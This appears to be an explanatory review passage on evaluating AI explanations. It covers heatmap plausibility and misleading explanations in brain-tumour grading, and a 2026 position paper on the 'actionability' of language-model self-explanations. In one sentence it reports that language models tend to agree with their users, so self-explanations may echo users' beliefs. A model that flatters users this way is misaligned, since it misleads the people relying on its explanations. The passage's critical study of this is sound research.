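Plausibility ratings of individual heatmaps can track correctness poorly. One heatmap for a tumour that the model graded correctly received an average rating of 3.1, while one for a tumour it graded incorrectly received 6.7. The researchers chose these and two other examples to illustrate the range, and they note an issue with the official grade of the second tumour.

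### Sixteen ways to draw a heatmap

Jin, Li and Hamarneh analysed misleading explanations from 16 heatmap methods. They had trained five similar neural networks to grade brain tumours and tested each on 74 scans, giving 370 outputs to explain. A heatmap's plausibility was the share of its highlighted features that fell inside a human-drawn outline of the tumour. They counted an explanation as misleading if its plausibility was much higher than the probability the network gave to the correct grade.

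Methods with higher average plausibility also had a higher percentage of misleading explanations, with a strong rank correlation. But this follows almost automatically from the definition, which counts an explanation as misleading if its plausibility is much higher than the probability the network gives the correct grade. All 16 methods explained the same networks, so these probabilities were the same for each method. Suppose the probability is 0.3 and "much higher" means a difference of at least 0.5. Raising a heatmap's plausibility from 0.7 to 0.9 would then make it misleading. A method with higher plausibility will therefore produce misleading explanations more often, unless the extra plausibility is mainly in its explanations of correct outputs.

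The extra plausibility also appeared when the model's outputs were wrong. Nobody made decisions with these heatmaps, so the result does not show that anyone was misled.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh also note that the 16 methods differed in faithfulness, so it is unclear whether the pattern would hold among faithful methods only. The pattern appeared among the five most faithful methods, but five are too few for a statistical test.

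Jin, Li and Hamarneh also compared 12 methods on the brain scans and on scans of knee injuries. A method's plausibility on one task correlated moderately with its plausibility on the other. They take this as a sign that plausibility may not carry over to new tasks. With only 12 methods, the correlation could equally mean that plausibility partly carries over.

### Plausibility that depends on the right answer

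Jin, Li and Hamarneh propose keeping measurements of plausibility as a step towards measuring usefulness. For a user who wants to verify a model's outputs, a good method gives plausible explanations when the model is right and implausible ones when it is wrong. Researchers can measure this as the correlation between the plausibility of the explanations and the correctness of the outputs.

Two methods can rank differently depending on whether they are judged by average plausibility or by how well their explanations help users spot wrong outputs. Suppose a model is right on eight of ten outputs. One method's explanations receive a plausibility rating of 8 out of 10 every time. Another's receive 7 when the model is right and 3 when it is wrong, for an average of 6.2. The first method has the higher average, but only the second helps users tell which outputs to doubt.

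Existing methods seem to do this weakly at best. Jin, Li and Hamarneh cite their earlier work with the brain scans, in which they found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the probability of the correct grade. They also cite a study in which they found no significant difference in plausibility between right and wrong outputs on two medical tasks. If the correlations are accurate, the assumption behind their first theorem is not quite true of these methods, but it is unclear whether plausibility differs enough between right and wrong outputs to help.

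For a developer looking for bias, a good method should produce an implausible explanation when the film classifier responds to "plot", even if the output is right. Jin, Li and Hamarneh therefore make the measure depend on the user's goal. For bias detection, it compares plausibility with the presence of a known biased feature.

A method could score perfectly on verification without explaining anything. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined one that highlights random content words when the model's output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong, so the highlights are a disguised confidence score. Such a score can be useful, and Jin, Li and Hamarneh suggest combining estimates of a model's uncertainty with plausibility. But a developer who wants to know why the model failed also needs a faithful explanation. Jin, Li and Hamarneh therefore treat faithfulness and a limit on the number of misleading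 explanations as basic requirements for any explanation method.

They also suggest telling users how often explanations are misleading, much as developers report error rates, and showing the model's second choice with its own explanation. A user who sees good reasons for two different grades is more likely to look closely at both. Palod and colleagues used similar two-sided explanations in their study of false trust, with promising but uncertain results.

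### Judging self-explanations by their use

In the July 2026 position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues take the idea of usefulness further. They argue that language models' self-explanations are often highly plausible and questionably faithful, but may be very "actionable", meaning they can help people make informed decisions and act on them. They want researchers to evaluate actionability directly.

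They find two faults in the usual measurements of plausibility. First, the measurements do not account for expertise. Medical terms that a doctor would recognise as nonsense may convince a lay reader. Second, comparing an explanation with a single human one does not allow for legitimate disagreement, for example about what counts as hate speech. They also note that language models tend to agree with their users, so a self-explanation may be plausible partly because it repeats what the user already believes.

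Herrewijnen and colleagues describe three uses for self-explanations, each with its own test:

- A language model can put the output of another explanation method into ordinary language. Researchers would test whether non-experts then interpret that output correctly and know when to overrule the model.
- It can supply arguments for a person to weigh, such as the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. Researchers would compare decisions made with and without them, including their accuracy, the time they took and the number of harmful overrides.
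- Several models can argue for different positions before a group decides. Researchers would examine whether the group considers more arguments and reaches better decisions.

The proposal addresses a complaint that others share. Zhang, Lakkaraju and colleagues write in *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, that explanations rarely influence how people work and that researchers often leave the purpose of an evaluation unclear. A test of use requires researchers to state that purpose.

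Herrewijnen and colleagues are inconsistent about faithfulness. They write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that actionability complements faithfulness but does not replace it. Yet they also recommend evaluating self-explanations as arguments rather than treating them as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning.

Both positions are defensible if they apply to different uses of explanations. A doctor who reads arguments for two diagnoses needs the evidence to be true and relevant, and can check it against the patient's records. Whether that evidence influenced the model's output matters much less. It matters a great deal for disputing a decision or finding the cause of an error, two other uses that Jacovi and Goldberg list. An applicant who contests a loan refusal on the grounds that the stated reason is false will not succeed if the model's decision depended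 on something else.

Herrewijnen and colleagues present no experiments, so they do not show that self-explanations are actionable. Tests of use can also give misleadingly good results if they are too short. The film classifier that responds to "plot" would seem reliable to users who saw only reviews in which the word accompanied praise, and a plausible but false explanation would do them no harm until they met a review that criticized the plot.
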